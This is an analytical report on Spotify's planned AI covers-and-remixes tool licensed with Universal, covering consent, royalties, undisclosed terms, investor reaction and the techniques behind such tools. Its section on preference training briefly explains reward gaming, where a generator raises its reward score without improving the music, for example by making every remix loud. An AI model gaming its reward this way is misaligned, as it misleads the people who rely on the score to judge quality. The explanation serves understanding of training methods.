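The joint announcement is firmest on consent, because the companies limited the tool to people who participate. This can benefit performers, who often have no veto under copyright alone. How much control they get depends on terms the companies left out of the announcement. A singer might welcome dance remixes but hate comic versions, or want to offer old hits but withhold a new album. If Spotify allows only a yes or no for a whole catalogue, the singer could not make those distinctions. The companies also did not say whether artists could withdraw later, or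 what would then happen to versions subscribers had already made.

According to the announcement, artists and songwriters will "directly share in the value generated" by licensed covers and remixes, but this wording is vague. "Value" could mean the add-on fees, the royalties from people playing the versions, or both. "Directly" might mean that Spotify will pay artists itself, or only that their payments will depend on how much people use their songs. Labels pay their artists under contracts that may be decades old. Nothing in the announcement changes those contracts, so two singers whose songs are used equally could receive quite different amounts.

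The companies also promised payment only for the covers and remixes themselves. Under Universal's settlement with Udio, artists who took part would also earn money when Udio trained its model on their work. Spotify may have agreed to something similar in private, but it has not said publicly whether it will train on Universal's recordings or what it would pay to do so.

Norström did not explain what credit would involve. Spotify could list the original singer as the performer of a fan-made version, or name them only as the source. A singer may not want to be credited with a performance they never gave. The choice also affects whether a search for the singer brings up fan-made versions next to their own records.

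The announcement gives the least support for "responsible AI". It does not identify the model, its developer or its training data, and it contains no rules about offensive lyrics or labelling the results as AI-made. The only responsible practice it describes is getting permission from the people whose songs the tool will use, but permission to sell a remix does not show how the developer trained the model.

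Niklas Gustavsson, a vice-president of engineering, told investors that Spotify had built the AI model behind its recommendations on licensed data. He did not say what data a cover or remix generator would be trained on.

Universal had used the term "artist-centric" before. In 2023 it and the French streaming service Deezer applied it to a royalty system that favoured artists with an established audience. Complete Music Update's *Spotify’s transformation into an AI slop factory commences* called the term Universal's usual code for "skewed entirely to the benefit of my shareholders and bonus", and warned that grassroots artists normally lose out. The article allowed that the term might be accurate this time, and added that it was about time something was songwriter-centric. The published terms are artist-centric in that they let artists refuse to take part, but neither company released the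 figures needed to judge whether the division of money is artist-centric too.

### What the companies did not disclose

| Matter | Disclosed on 21 May 2026 | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Price | An extra charge on top of Premium | The amount, and whether subscribers would pay monthly or for each version |
| Launch | Premium subscribers first | The date and the countries |
| Artists and songwriters | Only those who agree | Any names, or how many had agreed |
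| Revenue split | Artists and songwriters both get a share | The size of their shares, and what Spotify and Universal keep |
| The model | It uses generative AI | Who developed it, and its training data |
| Approval | Artists and songwriters choose whether to take part | Whether they can set limits or reject a particular version |
| Use outside Spotify | All Spotify users can play the versions | Whether subscribers can download them or release them elsewhere |

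The lack of named participants was a significant gap because the product depends on artists' consent. Claims Journal mentioned stars such as Taylor Swift and Drake in its report on the deal, but only to illustrate the size of Universal's roster. None of them had publicly agreed to take part. Universal could license its own rights in one negotiation, but each artist and songwriter would have to decide whether to participate.

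Approving each version individually would be hard at Spotify's scale. If a million subscribers each made two versions a month, somebody would have to review two million tracks. Spotify would more likely set rules in advance, such as blocking lyric changes to a song whose writer objects to them, and take down particular versions after complaints. The companies have not described either system. According to Music Business Worldwide, a patent portfolio linked to Universal covers systems for artist approval, automated division of revenue and digital watermarking of AI derivatives. This suggests that Universal has thought about the problem, but Spotify may not use the patented methods.

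The announcement does not state whether the tool's output can be used outside Spotify. The only clue is its reference to covers and remixes "on the Spotify platform", which fits the closed platform Universal insisted on with Udio but does not explicitly prohibit use elsewhere.

Cabili (2026), citing Billboard, reported in *Spotify and Universal Music struck a deal* that the launch date was unclear and the financial terms undisclosed. Some coverage mentioned the $5.99 a month that Bloomberg had reported in 2025, but that was the top price for the whole "Music Pro" bundle, so it is a poor guide to the price of a remix tool alone.

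### Taste, personal audio and concert tickets

The Investor Day was Spotify's third, after those of 2018 and 2022, and its first under co-chief executives Norström and Söderström. They expected investors to ask whether Spotify had only incremental growth left and whether AI would help or hurt the company. They said AI would help, because Spotify knows more than anyone else about what people like to listen to.

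Spotify buys general AI capability from the large technology companies and does not plan to build a competing model. It expects competition to keep lowering the price, and it spends its own resources on what it calls a large taste model.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Spotify trains such a model further on its own data. The company gives every track, artist and podcast a token, which the model can handle much like a word. The token represents both what the item is and how people use it. The model can then generate suggestions directly from someone's listening history and a request in ordinary language, whereas an older recommendation system would only infer them from past behaviour.

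The main material is the behaviour of Spotify's users, which produces 3.4 trillion signals a day. Spotify adds catalogue information, data from the tools that artists and publishers use, and information about events outside the service, such as who won an award.

Spotify (2026) reported in its recap of the event that early versions of the model had led people to save 9 per cent more songs from Autoplay, which keeps music going after an album or playlist ends. Podcast discovery from the home screen also improved by 9 per cent, and people interacted nearly 20 per cent more with the spoken messages of its AI DJ. These gains are useful to a service that depends on keeping subscribers, but they concern recommendation. Nothing in the presentations suggested that the model could make a remix, although it could help Spotify decide who would enjoy a particular one.

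Söderström described a move from recommending media to generating it, and the most developed examples were spoken audio. Subscribers will be able to request a "personal podcast", a short piece of audio that Spotify generates for them alone. Maya Prohovnik, who runs podcast products, had one that covered local news, technology headlines and a nearby show by an artist she had been listening to. A separate desktop program, Studio by Spotify Labs, will make similar briefings and can, with permission, draw on a user's calendar and inbox. Spotify promised the program "soon", as a research preview in more than 20 markets.

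Among the products, a planned feature for runners came closest to altering music. A user could ask for a 30-minute run at a certain pace, and Spotify would choose songs to their taste, adjust their tempo to match, blend the transitions and add spoken coaching. This changes how a recording plays without creating a new performance, so it is much simpler than an AI cover.

Söderström said that personal media needed "a trusted private space", not a public feed. Spotify has nevertheless chosen to let everyone play fan-made covers and remixes. Unlike a bad personal briefing, which wastes one person's time, a bad remix can reach people who never asked for it, with a well-known singer's name attached.

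The other big music announcement was Reserved, which sets aside two concert tickets for each of an artist's most dedicated fans before general sale. Spotify picks the fans by how much they stream and save, how far they explore the artist's catalogue and how they otherwise engage with the artist on Spotify. They usually have about a day to buy the tickets. According to Spotify's *You Know Every Song. We Saved You Two Tickets. Introducing Reserved*, Reserved is open to eligible Premium subscribers aged 18 and over, starting in the United States. The concert company Live Nation is the first partner.

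The joint announcement, Hellman's talk and Spotify's recap give no launch date for the covers and remixes tool. Some reports said it would launch in the United States in the summer of 2026, but they probably used the date for Reserved, which Spotify announced within minutes of the tool and scheduled for that summer.

Spotify also set financial targets for 2030. It expects revenue to grow by a mid-teens percentage each year and operating margin to rise above 20 per cent, from 12.8 per cent in 2025. It wants a gross margin, the share of revenue left after royalties and other direct costs, of 35 to 40 per cent, up from 32 per cent. At 15 per cent annual growth, revenue would rise from €17 billion in 2025 to about €34 billion in 2030.

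Norström separately repeated three long-term ambitions that he called "north stars": 1 billion subscribers, 100 billion in revenue and a gross margin above 40 per cent. These have no deadline. Hypebot's *Key Music Takeaways from Spotify Investor Day 2026* (2026) reported a target of 1 billion subscribers by 2030, but Spotify expects 1 billion *users* by then, most of whom may listen for free. To reach 1 billion subscribers by the end of 2030, Spotify would have to increase their number by nearly 30 per cent a year, up from 13 per cent a year since 2022.

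### Why Spotify wants add-ons

The remix tool is part of a pricing strategy. To explain it, Norström and Söderström said that listening and willingness to pay both follow a power law, in which a small number of people account for a very large share of the total. With a single price, Spotify collects the same amount from someone who plays music all day and might gladly pay twice the price of Premium as from someone who would cancel if it rose by a dollar.

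Spotify already has a free service and cheaper plans for students and families. Add-ons extend this range upwards, letting Spotify charge its keenest users more without raising the price for everybody. It has also made several general price rises and plans to make more.

Norström admitted that he had expected the first add-on to involve music. Audiobooks came first because Spotify could sell more hours to people who used up their allowance. A music add-on is harder to design because Premium already includes unlimited music, so Spotify has to charge for something other than more listening. Letting people change the songs is one of the few options that subscribers could not already get from another service with the same catalogue.

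More than a million people had bought Audiobooks+ in under a year, and Spotify expected it to reach $100 million in annualised revenue in July 2026. These subscribers also spend more over time and stay longer. But they were probably already among Spotify's most committed users, so it is unclear how much of the difference the add-on caused.

Even this success amounts to only about half a per cent of Spotify's 2025 revenue. A music add-on might do better because far more people use Spotify for music. If 1 per cent of the 293 million subscribers paid $5.99 a month, the add-on would bring in about $210 million a year, or around 1 per cent of revenue, before Spotify paid rights holders and the cost of running the software. To change Spotify's finances on its own, the tool would need to attract many more users than that or reduce cancellations substantially. Spotify's strategy relies on many such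 products, each with a fairly small market.

Generative products also cost Spotify more in computing than streaming does, because each new recording takes computing power to generate, while playing a finished one takes very little. Söderström's answer was to include some AI in the free service and more in Premium, and to sell the most demanding uses as add-ons. For personal podcasts, Premium will include a monthly allowance of credits, with more for sale. Spotify could use credits for covers and remixes too, but it has not announced that it will.

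The Finnish equity research company Inderes, in *Spotify Investor Day 2026* (2026), judged separate add-ons more sophisticated than the single expensive plan with all the extras that some investors had expected, because in theory there is no limit to what one person might spend on them. It also noted that add-ons make revenue per user considerably harder to forecast. An outsider could hardly begin to forecast it for the remix tool without a price, a launch date or the share that goes to rights holders.

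Christian Luiga, Spotify's chief financial officer, told investors that add-ons would help raise the profit margin on music. That would follow only if Spotify keeps a larger share of the add-on fee than of an ordinary subscription. The labels have good reason to resist this, because they supply the songs and a fee for altering them is partly a charge for what the labels own.

### The share price and the analysts

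Spotify's shares closed 13 per cent higher that day, the figure given by Knoblauch and Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era*. Claims Journal reported a rise of around 16 per cent and Hypebot 15 per cent. These higher figures probably date from earlier in the day, since Knoblauch reported that the shares had at one point been heading for their best day ever but finished with their fifth-biggest gain.

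AJ Bell's *Spotify Technology SA (SPOT)* (2026), a page of market data from the British investment platform, shows a closing price of $489.93 on 21 May. If the shares rose 13 per cent to reach that price, they were at about $434 the day before, and a 16 per cent rise would have taken them to about $503. They were up a further 6 per cent when AJ Bell recorded them on 22 May, but still well below their high of $785 over the previous year.

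The rise probably had more to do with the forecasts Spotify issued the same day than with AI remixes. The forecasts were better than many analysts had expected. Analysts polled by the data company FactSet had predicted revenue growth of 10.6 per cent in 2026, 14 per cent in 2027 and 12.7 per cent in 2028, while Spotify forecast growth in the mid-teens through 2030. For a company with €17 billion in revenue, a few extra percentage points of growth each year would bring in far more than remix fees plausibly could in their first year. The licences may still have reassured investors who feared that AI music services would take Spotify's listeners.

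*Some Notes from Spotify's 2026 Investor Day* (2026), from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argued that Spotify was in a stronger bargaining position because it did not need every label to launch the tool. It also predicted that the other labels would probably follow soon. This is plausible, since artists on those labels may ask why they can't earn money from the tool once Universal's artists can.

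But Spotify had only announced the tool, and subscribers who pay extra to remix their favourite songs will care a good deal about which songs are missing. The argument also covers only the labels. Spotify can use competition between labels to negotiate, but that does little to persuade a singer who dislikes the idea.

### Piracy, slop and the charge of inconsistency

Hellman defended the tool by comparing AI covers with music piracy. He said generative AI had produced a surge of covers, remixes and reinterpretations, that things were starting to feel like "the Wild West", and that artists could lose control of their work while others made money from it. He said Spotify had dealt with piracy by offering a legal service that was better than the illegal ones, and that it would now do the same with "today's rogue alternatives".

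The comparison is strongest on enforcement. "Heart on My Sleeve" kept circulating after Universal's takedown notices, and removing one AI cover does not prevent the next. If people are going to make these tracks anyway, artists may be better off with a service that requires their consent and pays them. Piracy became less of a threat to the industry once streaming made nearly any song easy to find legally, and Spotify says it has since paid more than $70 billion to the music business.

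The comparison with piracy is weaker on how Spotify won people over. Spotify's free service matched piracy on price, and its catalogue was close to complete. The remix tool will cost extra and will lack every song whose artist or writers decline. Someone who wants a missing song can still use an unlicensed tool, and the missing songs may well include those of the artists who most want to stop unlicensed versions. Letting people listen to the results for free doesn't help those who want to make a remix.

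Piracy and AI covers also harm artists in different ways. A legal service could replace a pirated copy with a paid stream of the same recording, whereas a fan-made cover is an additional track. If the cover is licensed, the owners of the original get paid, but it still competes for attention with all the other music on Spotify, including music by people who never agreed to the licensing.

According to Cabili, Udio, Hook and Klay were also developing ways to modify licensed recordings by May 2026. Cabili described remixing as one of the AI uses that the music industry finds relatively palatable. Spotify's tool is therefore an alternative to those companies' products as well as to unlicensed ones, with the advantage that hundreds of millions of people already use Spotify.

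Complete Music Update called Spotify an "AI slop factory" in its headline. Slop is AI-made content that people produce in bulk with little care. Spotify answered in general terms at the Investor Day. Norström said the company does not capture attention "with empty calories", and executives cited surveys in which users reported feeling good about almost 90 per cent of the time they spend on the service.

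Those surveys describe Spotify before fan-made versions arrive. Artists' consent does not ensure quality, because an artist can license many dull remixes as easily as one good one. The add-on fee will probably discourage people who want to flood the service. A limit on how many versions each subscriber could make would be more effective, but Spotify has not announced one.

In July, Kołodziej (2026) made a sharper criticism in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, published on the music-business site Hypebot. He accused Spotify of policing one distortion of the music market while making money from another. Spotify has spent years fighting fake plays, which take royalties from artists who earned them honestly, but it now wants its customers to generate synthetic versions of existing songs at scale. He wrote that the listeners may be real, but the music is "artificial,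 derivative, and likely to favor catalog songs that were already winning".

Kołodziej accepts some uses of AI in music. He compared it to drum machines and Auto-Tune, and thought it could help someone who can't afford a studio finish a song. But he objects to using a finished song as raw material for a consumer product. The artist has already chosen one vocal take over another and decided whether the song needs another chorus, he argued, and Spotify would sell people a way to undo those choices. He also rejected the comparison with human covers, because Johnny Cash put himself into "Hurt" and risked embarrassment, while software can produce a variation without any reason to.

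Spotify can answer the charge of inconsistency fairly well. Its rules against fake plays target deception about who is listening, and its rules on cloned voices target imitation without permission, so neither prohibits AI itself. Söderström had said in February that Spotify should not decide which tools musicians use, and a licensed remix with real listeners breaks no principle that Spotify has stated.

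The artistic objection is partly for each artist to decide. Those who agree with Kołodziej can decline to take part, and others may be delighted to hear what fans do with their songs. His point about songs that are "already winning" is harder to answer, because an opt-in rule does not help a little-known musician whose listeners spend their time on new versions of old hits.

The two sides also differ on how much people want this music. Earlier in May, Spotify told Sherwood News that it was "still seeing very low levels of interest in primarily prompt generated music". About two weeks later, Hellman described a surge of AI covers and remixes that made a legal alternative necessary. Both can be true if people make far more of this music than anyone listens to, or if they care more about a new version of a song they love than about a new song with no particular artist behind it. Spotify is counting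 on the second explanation. If the first is more accurate, the tool may still appeal to people who enjoy making remixes, but it will earn artists little from other people's listening.

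## How AI makes a cover or remix, and Spotify's plan to learn from listeners

Spotify has not published the design of its covers and remixes tool, but researchers have published methods for every step of making a cover or remix. These methods show how such a tool can work and where it is likely to go wrong, though Spotify may combine them differently or use its own.

### A folk song becomes a dance track

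Suppose Joe Adair's recording of "The Late Ferry" is a folk song for voice, acoustic guitar and fiddle at 96 beats a minute, and a subscriber asks for a dance version at 124. The software could keep Adair's vocal and build a new track around it, as a human remixer would. To do that, it would first have to separate the vocal from the instruments in the finished recording.

A separation program turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A neural network estimates how much of each point on the chart belongs to the voice. The program keeps that share and converts it back into sound. A voice and a fiddle often occupy the same frequencies at the same time, so the extracted vocal keeps a little of the fiddle and loses a little of the voice.

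Lu, Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 9.8 decibels for separating songs into voice, drums, bass and everything else in *Music Source Separation with Band-Split RoPE Transformer* (2023). At that level, the correct sound in a separated part has roughly nine and a half times as much energy as the errors. A loud drum beat will hide most of the errors, but they are easier to hear in a quiet passage.

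Spotify may not need to separate every song, because labels often hold the individual tracks from a recording session and could supply them. The tracks for older records may be lost or incomplete.

The vocal also has to fit the new tempo. A four-bar phrase lasts 10 seconds at 96 beats a minute and 7.7 seconds at 124, so the software must shorten it by nearly a quarter without raising its pitch. Spotify already does something similar in Running Mode, a feature for runners that it previewed at the Investor Day. Söderström said the company had begun rolling it out the week before its August earnings call, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Spotify Technology S.A. (SPOT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Folk singers rarely keep strict time, so the software would also have to find each beat in Adair's performance and move the late ones into time. Doing this too strictly would remove some of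 the phrasing that people liked.

The accompaniment is harder because the software has to compose and perform it. One second of CD-quality stereo contains 88,200 numbers, far too many for a model to predict one by one over a whole song. Many systems therefore use a codec, a pair of networks in which one compresses sound into a short series of codes and the other rebuilds the sound from them.

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), by Copet, Kreuk and colleagues at Meta, describes MusicGen, a model that uses a codec to turn music into numerical codes. The codec represents each fiftieth of a second with four codes, each from a list of 2,048. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each of the others corrects part of the remaining error. A second of music becomes 200 codes, and a three-minute song becomes 36,000. MusicGen generates music by predicting these codes,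 much as a language model predicts words.

For a cover or remix, the new music also has to follow the original tune. MusicGen can analyse a reference recording to find which of the twelve notes of the Western scale is strongest at each moment, then generate music from that outline and a written description such as "upbeat house track with piano". When Copet and colleagues gave the model a fuller outline in training, it tended to reproduce the reference recording, so they kept only the strongest note. Any remix tool involves a similar compromise, because too little information from the original makes the song hard to recognise, while too much may lead the software to copy the old arrangement.

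AI models still have difficulty following a melody closely. *MuseControlLite* (Tsai et al., 2025) improved a model's melody accuracy from 56.6 to 61.1 per cent by giving it better information about where in the piece each part of the tune belonged. Commercial systems that train on far more music may do better. But a fan who knows "The Late Ferry" well will notice at once if the chorus departs from the original melody, and so will Hanna Brandt, who wrote it.

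Other systems start with random noise instead of predicting codes in sequence. ACE-Step, which Gong and colleagues released in 2025, gradually removes the noise from a compressed form of the audio, guided by a description and lyrics. Its developers demonstrated remixing, lyric editing and voice cloning with it. It can make four minutes of music in 20 seconds on one data-centre processor. At that speed, a subscriber could reasonably ask for several versions and throw most of them away.

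In the last step, the software lines up Adair's vocal with the new drums, bass and synthesisers and balances their volume. A system that generates the whole track in one pass can skip this, but it would replace Adair's singing with a synthetic imitation.

### Changing the singer

Making a cover in the voice of Mina Solheim, who has never sung the song, requires another step. According to Music Business Worldwide, the Financial Times listed a version that sounds as if a different artist is covering the song as one example of what Spotify's tool will do.

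Voice-conversion software separates Adair's singing into the words, the pitch and the timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. It keeps the words and the pitch, replaces Adair's timbre with one derived from recordings of Solheim, and synthesises a new vocal. If Solheim has a higher range, the software can also raise the tune.

The result may match Solheim's voice but not Solheim's singing style. *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025*, by Violeta and colleagues, compared 26 systems in large listening tests. The best systems came close to real recordings in matching the singer's identity, but had more trouble with style, particularly breathiness, slides between notes and vibrato. A singer might mind the wrong style more than a poor likeness, because listeners will recognise the voice and assume the style is the singer's too.

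Söderström told investors in August that Spotify's remixes would involve "real artists with real voices" and that "you're listening to real people". That description fits a dance remix that keeps Adair's own vocal, but it hardly fits a cover in Solheim's voice, since Solheim never sang it.

### How fans' choices would train the model

On the same call, on 4 August 2026, Söderström said Spotify plans to improve its model by releasing the tool to some users as a research preview. Fans of an artist will remix that artist's songs and say which of two remixes they prefer, and Spotify will train the model on their answers. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it doesn’t need deals with all the majors* (2026) reported the plan alongside Spotify's licence with Merlin, which the company had announced hours earlier.

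Söderström said the preview was what would guarantee the product's quality, "not a test of the product." Spotify could begin the preview with a few participating artists instead of a full catalogue, provided that each has enough fans who want to make remixes.

Söderström called the method reinforcement learning, in which a model produces something, receives a score and changes so as to score higher next time. A fan who prefers one remix to another has not given either of them a score. Developers usually deal with this by training a second model, the reward model, to give each version a score, r, that predicts people's choices:

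P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

P is the probability that a listener prefers version A, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If one dance version of "The Late Ferry" scores 2.5 and another scores 1.5, the first leads by one point, so the probability that a listener prefers it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.368), or about 73 per cent.

| A's lead over B | Chance that a listener prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
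| 1 point | 73% |
| 2 points | 88% |
| 3 points | 95% |

The early scores are little better than guesses, and training corrects them with each choice. If a fan picks A from the pair above, the likelier choice, training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the fan picks B, which had a 27 per cent chance, training narrows the gap, and the correction is nearly three times as strong. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score remixes that no fan has heard.

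The generator then makes many versions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce versions like those that scored well. Developers normally add a penalty if the generator changes too much from its original form, because it can otherwise raise its score without improving the music. If fans tended to choose the louder of two remixes, for example, the generator could learn to make everything loud.

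Spotify has not said whether it will use a separate reward model. Another common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula but trains the generator on people's choices without a separate reward model.

### Google's MusicRL and later work

Google applied preference training to music before Spotify announced its plan. In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues started with MusicLM, a model that makes music from written descriptions. Google had put MusicLM online in its AI Test Kitchen app, where each request produced two clips and the user could give a trophy to the better one. The researchers collected 300,000 of these choices, trained a reward model on them and used it to tune MusicLM.

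They also tuned one version of MusicLM with automatic scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched the description, and another with both those scores and the users' choices. In a separate test, listeners preferred all three tuned versions to the original. The version tuned only with automatic scores won 65 per cent of its comparisons with the original, tied 22 per cent and lost 13 per cent. The version tuned with both kinds of feedback did best overall.

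Cideron and colleagues found that sound quality and a good match to the description explained only part of what people liked. This suggests that listeners' choices contain information that automatic measures miss, which supports Söderström's plan. But the public version of MusicLM avoided vocals and would not imitate named artists, so its users had no favourite original to compare the clips with. Someone judging a dance version of "The Late Ferry" will also care whether it still feels like the same song.

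Developers have since applied similar methods to complete songs with vocals. LeVo, a song generator that Lei and colleagues described in 2025, uses direct preference optimisation to improve musicality, the match between singing and lyrics, and how closely the song follows the user's request. The researchers partly automated the creation of the preference data. This is cheaper than asking people about every pair, but the results depend on how well the automatic judgments reflect listeners' taste.

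Music Arena, which Kim, Chi and colleagues launched in 2025, lets the public compare clips from competing music generators. It also records how people listen to each clip and invites them to explain their choices in writing. Its main purpose is to evaluate generators, but the listening records and comments would also be useful for training them, because a choice alone does not show whether someone disliked the drums or the singing.

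Suno's comparisons between two versions of each song also resemble what Söderström described. The main difference is that in Spotify's plan, people will judge new versions of songs they already love.

### How much 777 million users would help

Söderström told investors that Spotify had "777 million people and music fans to do reinforcement learning with", and called this its unique advantage. That was Spotify's total number of monthly users, most of whom used the free service. The finished tool will be for Premium subscribers, of whom Spotify (2026) reported 300 million at the time. According to Interspace Music's *Spotify Q2*, even that number includes every member of a Family or Duo plan and people whose payment failed within the last 30 days.

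Only some subscribers will want to pay more to remix songs. If 1 per cent bought the add-on, Spotify would have 3 million people making comparisons, not far above the 2 million paying subscribers Suno reported in September. The preview will be smaller still, since it is only for selected fans of participating artists.

Preference training needs far fewer than 777 million people, though. If 30,000 fans, or 0.004 per cent of Spotify's users, made ten comparisons each, Spotify would have as many choices as Google collected for MusicRL. A smaller company with a popular music generator could probably find that many fans too, so audience size is a weaker advantage than Söderström suggested.

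Spotify's advantage more plausibly lies in knowing who its listeners are. It can invite people who have played "The Late Ferry" hundreds of times and will notice if a remix has lost what made the song good. Spotify plans to let all users play fan-made versions, so it could also learn from whether people skip a version, save it or return to it a month later. Suno gets this information only from listening on its own service. But a play is harder to interpret than a direct choice. People may play a remix because a friend sent it or because the singer is famous, even if a less prominent version is better.

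The people who take part will not represent everyone who hears the results. Listeners who would be annoyed to find a dance version of a folk song in a playlist are presumably less likely to volunteer to make one. A fan of Adair's folk records may also know little about dance music, so Spotify might need fans of both to judge whether the remix works.

A fan's choice between two remixes doesn't show whether they like either one. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the result. If a fan picks the better of two bad remixes, the reward model learns which one they preferred but not that both were bad. Spotify could address this by letting fans reject both or by asking whether they would listen again.

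The formula also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If 60 out of 100 fans prefer A, it gives A a lead of about 0.4 points, whether the other 40 thought B was slightly better or couldn't stand A. A single model trained to satisfy the average fan could fail to produce the stranger versions that a minority would have loved. Spotify could reduce this problem by training a separate model on each group's choices, but each model would then have less data to learn from.

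The score in the method Söderström described does not include the artist's opinion. Artists would instead choose beforehand which songs to make available. The May announcement had not explained whether they could offer some songs and withhold others. But once Adair has offered "The Late Ferry", the fans' choices determine what the model learns to do with it. If they like his voice sped up to a very high pitch, the score will favour remixes that do that.

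Asking Adair to join the comparisons would not help much, because listeners' thousands of choices would far outnumber his few dozen. Spotify would do better to treat his objections as limits, for example by refusing to speed up his voice beyond a certain point, even if faster versions score well. Söderström did not mention such limits on the call.

### Has the preview begun?

Spotify had not announced the start of the remix preview by early December 2026, and press reports from late October and late November do not mention one under way.

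Spotify has released a different product under the same label, which can give the opposite impression. When it published its second-quarter results, it said that Studio by Spotify Labs, the desktop program first shown at the Investor Day, was beginning a gradual rollout "as a research preview". Studio is separate from the covers and remixes tool, as are personal podcasts, which were reaching some American subscribers in beta at the same time.

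At the end of October, Music Business Worldwide mentioned the remix preview only as the next step Söderström had described in August. In late November, the German trade magazine MusikWoche covered Spotify chief financial officer Christian Luiga's appearance at a Morgan Stanley conference. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*, reported that Luiga would not give a launch date. He said Spotify believed its product was ready, but the company still needed artists' consent.

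This does not fit easily with what Söderström had said before. In February he said the technology was ready, but in August he said there was "more work to do before launch" and that fans' choices would make the model better. Luiga may have meant only that the software works well enough to release. Otherwise, Spotify has either dropped the idea of a preview before launch, gathered the data privately, or decided it can do without the data for now.

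Private testing is plausible. Söderström said in August that he was "very excited about what we're seeing internally", so people at Spotify were already using some version of the tool. A few hundred employees could find obvious faults but would be a poor substitute for the fans Söderström wanted. If Spotify keeps to the first-quarter launch the Financial Times reported, it has less than four months for a public preview. It could also start with a modest model and let paying subscribers improve it, though they would be paying for the version with the most faults.

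### What participating songs may teach the model

An artist who agrees to remixes may not know whether Spotify will train a model on their music. The tool has to process Adair's recording each time a subscriber remixes it, but it can do that without changing the model. Training is a separate use that could happen at two stages.

Before launch, Spotify or another developer has to train the generator on a large amount of music. Spotify has not said whether the training music includes participating artists' songs or, if not, whose recordings it used. Interspace Music wrote that the Merlin licence "expands the training catalogue", but did not attribute this claim to Spotify. On the earnings call, Söderström said only that the licence let Merlin's artists make their music available for covers and remixes.

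Söderström said that Spotify's large taste model, which makes recommendations, started from an open-source model, but this does not show how Spotify built the remix generator. Spotify has promised upfront agreements, which suggests that it has licensed the generator's training data, but it has not said so.

Söderström was clearer about the later stage, preference training. Fans will compare versions of participating artists' songs, and their choices will change the model. If they prefer remixes of "The Late Ferry" that keep the fiddle, the model may start keeping more acoustic instruments when people remix other folk songs. Adair's song will then have helped improve a product that earns money from other artists' music, even if the generator never trained on his original recording.

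If Adair changes his mind, Spotify could immediately stop offering "The Late Ferry" for remixes, but it could not easily remove what the model learned from the song, because training spreads the song's effect across a very large number of the model's internal values. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the song, which is expensive. The unpublished licences may specify what Spotify must do when an artist withdraws a song.

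It is also hard to work out what a song contributed to training. When somebody remixes "The Late Ferry", Spotify knows which song they used, but it cannot look up which of thousands of other songs helped the model generate a good bass line. According to TechSpot's *Spotify plans to let users remix artists' songs using AI next year* (2026), Sony has reportedly developed technology to identify the original music that influenced an AI track. Spotify has not said that it will use such technology.

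### Watermarks and the patents linked to Universal

Spotify will know which tracks on its service are fan-made versions because its own tool will have made them. If somebody records one and uploads it to another service, that service won't know it is a fan-made version. A watermark can help by adding a faint signal to the audio that software can detect and people ideally can't hear. A fingerprint leaves the audio unchanged and identifies a track by comparing its sound with a database of known recordings.

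In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta trained two networks together, one to add a watermark and one to find it. Their system, AudioSeal, can locate the watermark within a longer recording, so it could pick out a few seconds of synthetic singing in a genuine performance.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values. That is enough to identify the service that made a track, but not enough to give every fan-made version its own number. Two million versions would need 21 bits. A longer message could identify the exact remix and the songs it came from, but it is harder to hide and to recover intact.

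Watermarks can also be damaged, by accident or on purpose. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, tested nine systems against 22 types of attack, and none withstood them all. Passing a track through a codec like MusicGen's can remove a watermark, because the codec discards much of the data it doesn't need to rebuild the audible music. A watermark would probably be enough to catch most people who casually repost a remix, but not someone determined to hide its source.

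The patents linked to Universal deal with watermarking, artist approval and automatic division of revenue. If a subscriber asked for a dance version of "The Late Ferry", a system combining these functions could check what Adair and Brandt have allowed, generate the track and mark it with an identifier. Each time somebody played the track, the system would use the identifier to look up who should be paid and in what shares.

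Approval is probably the hardest of these to automate. Software can easily enforce a ban on changing the lyrics, but a rule against remixes that mock the original would be much harder to apply, since a harmless request can produce an unintentionally ridiculous track.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it is not evidence that Spotify or anyone else has built the invention or that it works well.

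## How fan-made versions would be paid for and counted

Spotify has not published payment terms for fan-made versions. Details of the plan come from two executives' remarks at investor conferences and a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, all from between September and November 2026. Rights holders would earn money from the royalty pool when people play fan-made versions, and subscribers would also pay a fee to make them.

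Söderström said at a Goldman Sachs conference on 9 September that if a fan remixes an artist's song, "that actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". He presented the tool as a new source of income for artists from the 1980s and 1990s, who now have to hope that another artist will cover or remix one of their songs.

On 30 October the Financial Times reported that royalties from fan-made remixes would go to the artists behind the original songs, and that Spotify was building a way to include remixes in playlists and count their plays toward the original tracks on its charts. Spotify declined to comment, according to Music Business Worldwide, which relayed the report.

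In November Luiga, the finance chief, told the Morgan Stanley conference that Spotify would pay for remix streams from the pool, as it does for any other song. Schwarzkopp reports that Luiga also wanted to charge for the feature in a way that preserved the margin for Spotify and "them", probably meaning the labels. Luiga saw no need to hurry, because Spotify wanted a model that would last many years.

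Preserving the margin is a more modest aim than Luiga's in May, when he told investors that add-ons would help raise the profit margin on music. Luiga gave no figure, but the simplest way to preserve the margin would be to give rights holders about two thirds of the add-on fee, as Spotify says it does with its other revenue.

The phrase "artists behind the original songs" is also imprecise, since Spotify does not normally pay artists directly. In Schwarzkopp's summary of the Financial Times report, the money goes to the original songs' rights holders, which is probably closer to how it would work.

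Even so, the plan would give some performers more than copyright law does. Joe Adair earns nothing when a band covers "The Late Ferry", but under the reported plan a fan-made cover would earn money for both his side and Hanna Brandt's, even if software generated every sound in it. This supports Söderström's argument about older artists, particularly singers who did not write their own hits.

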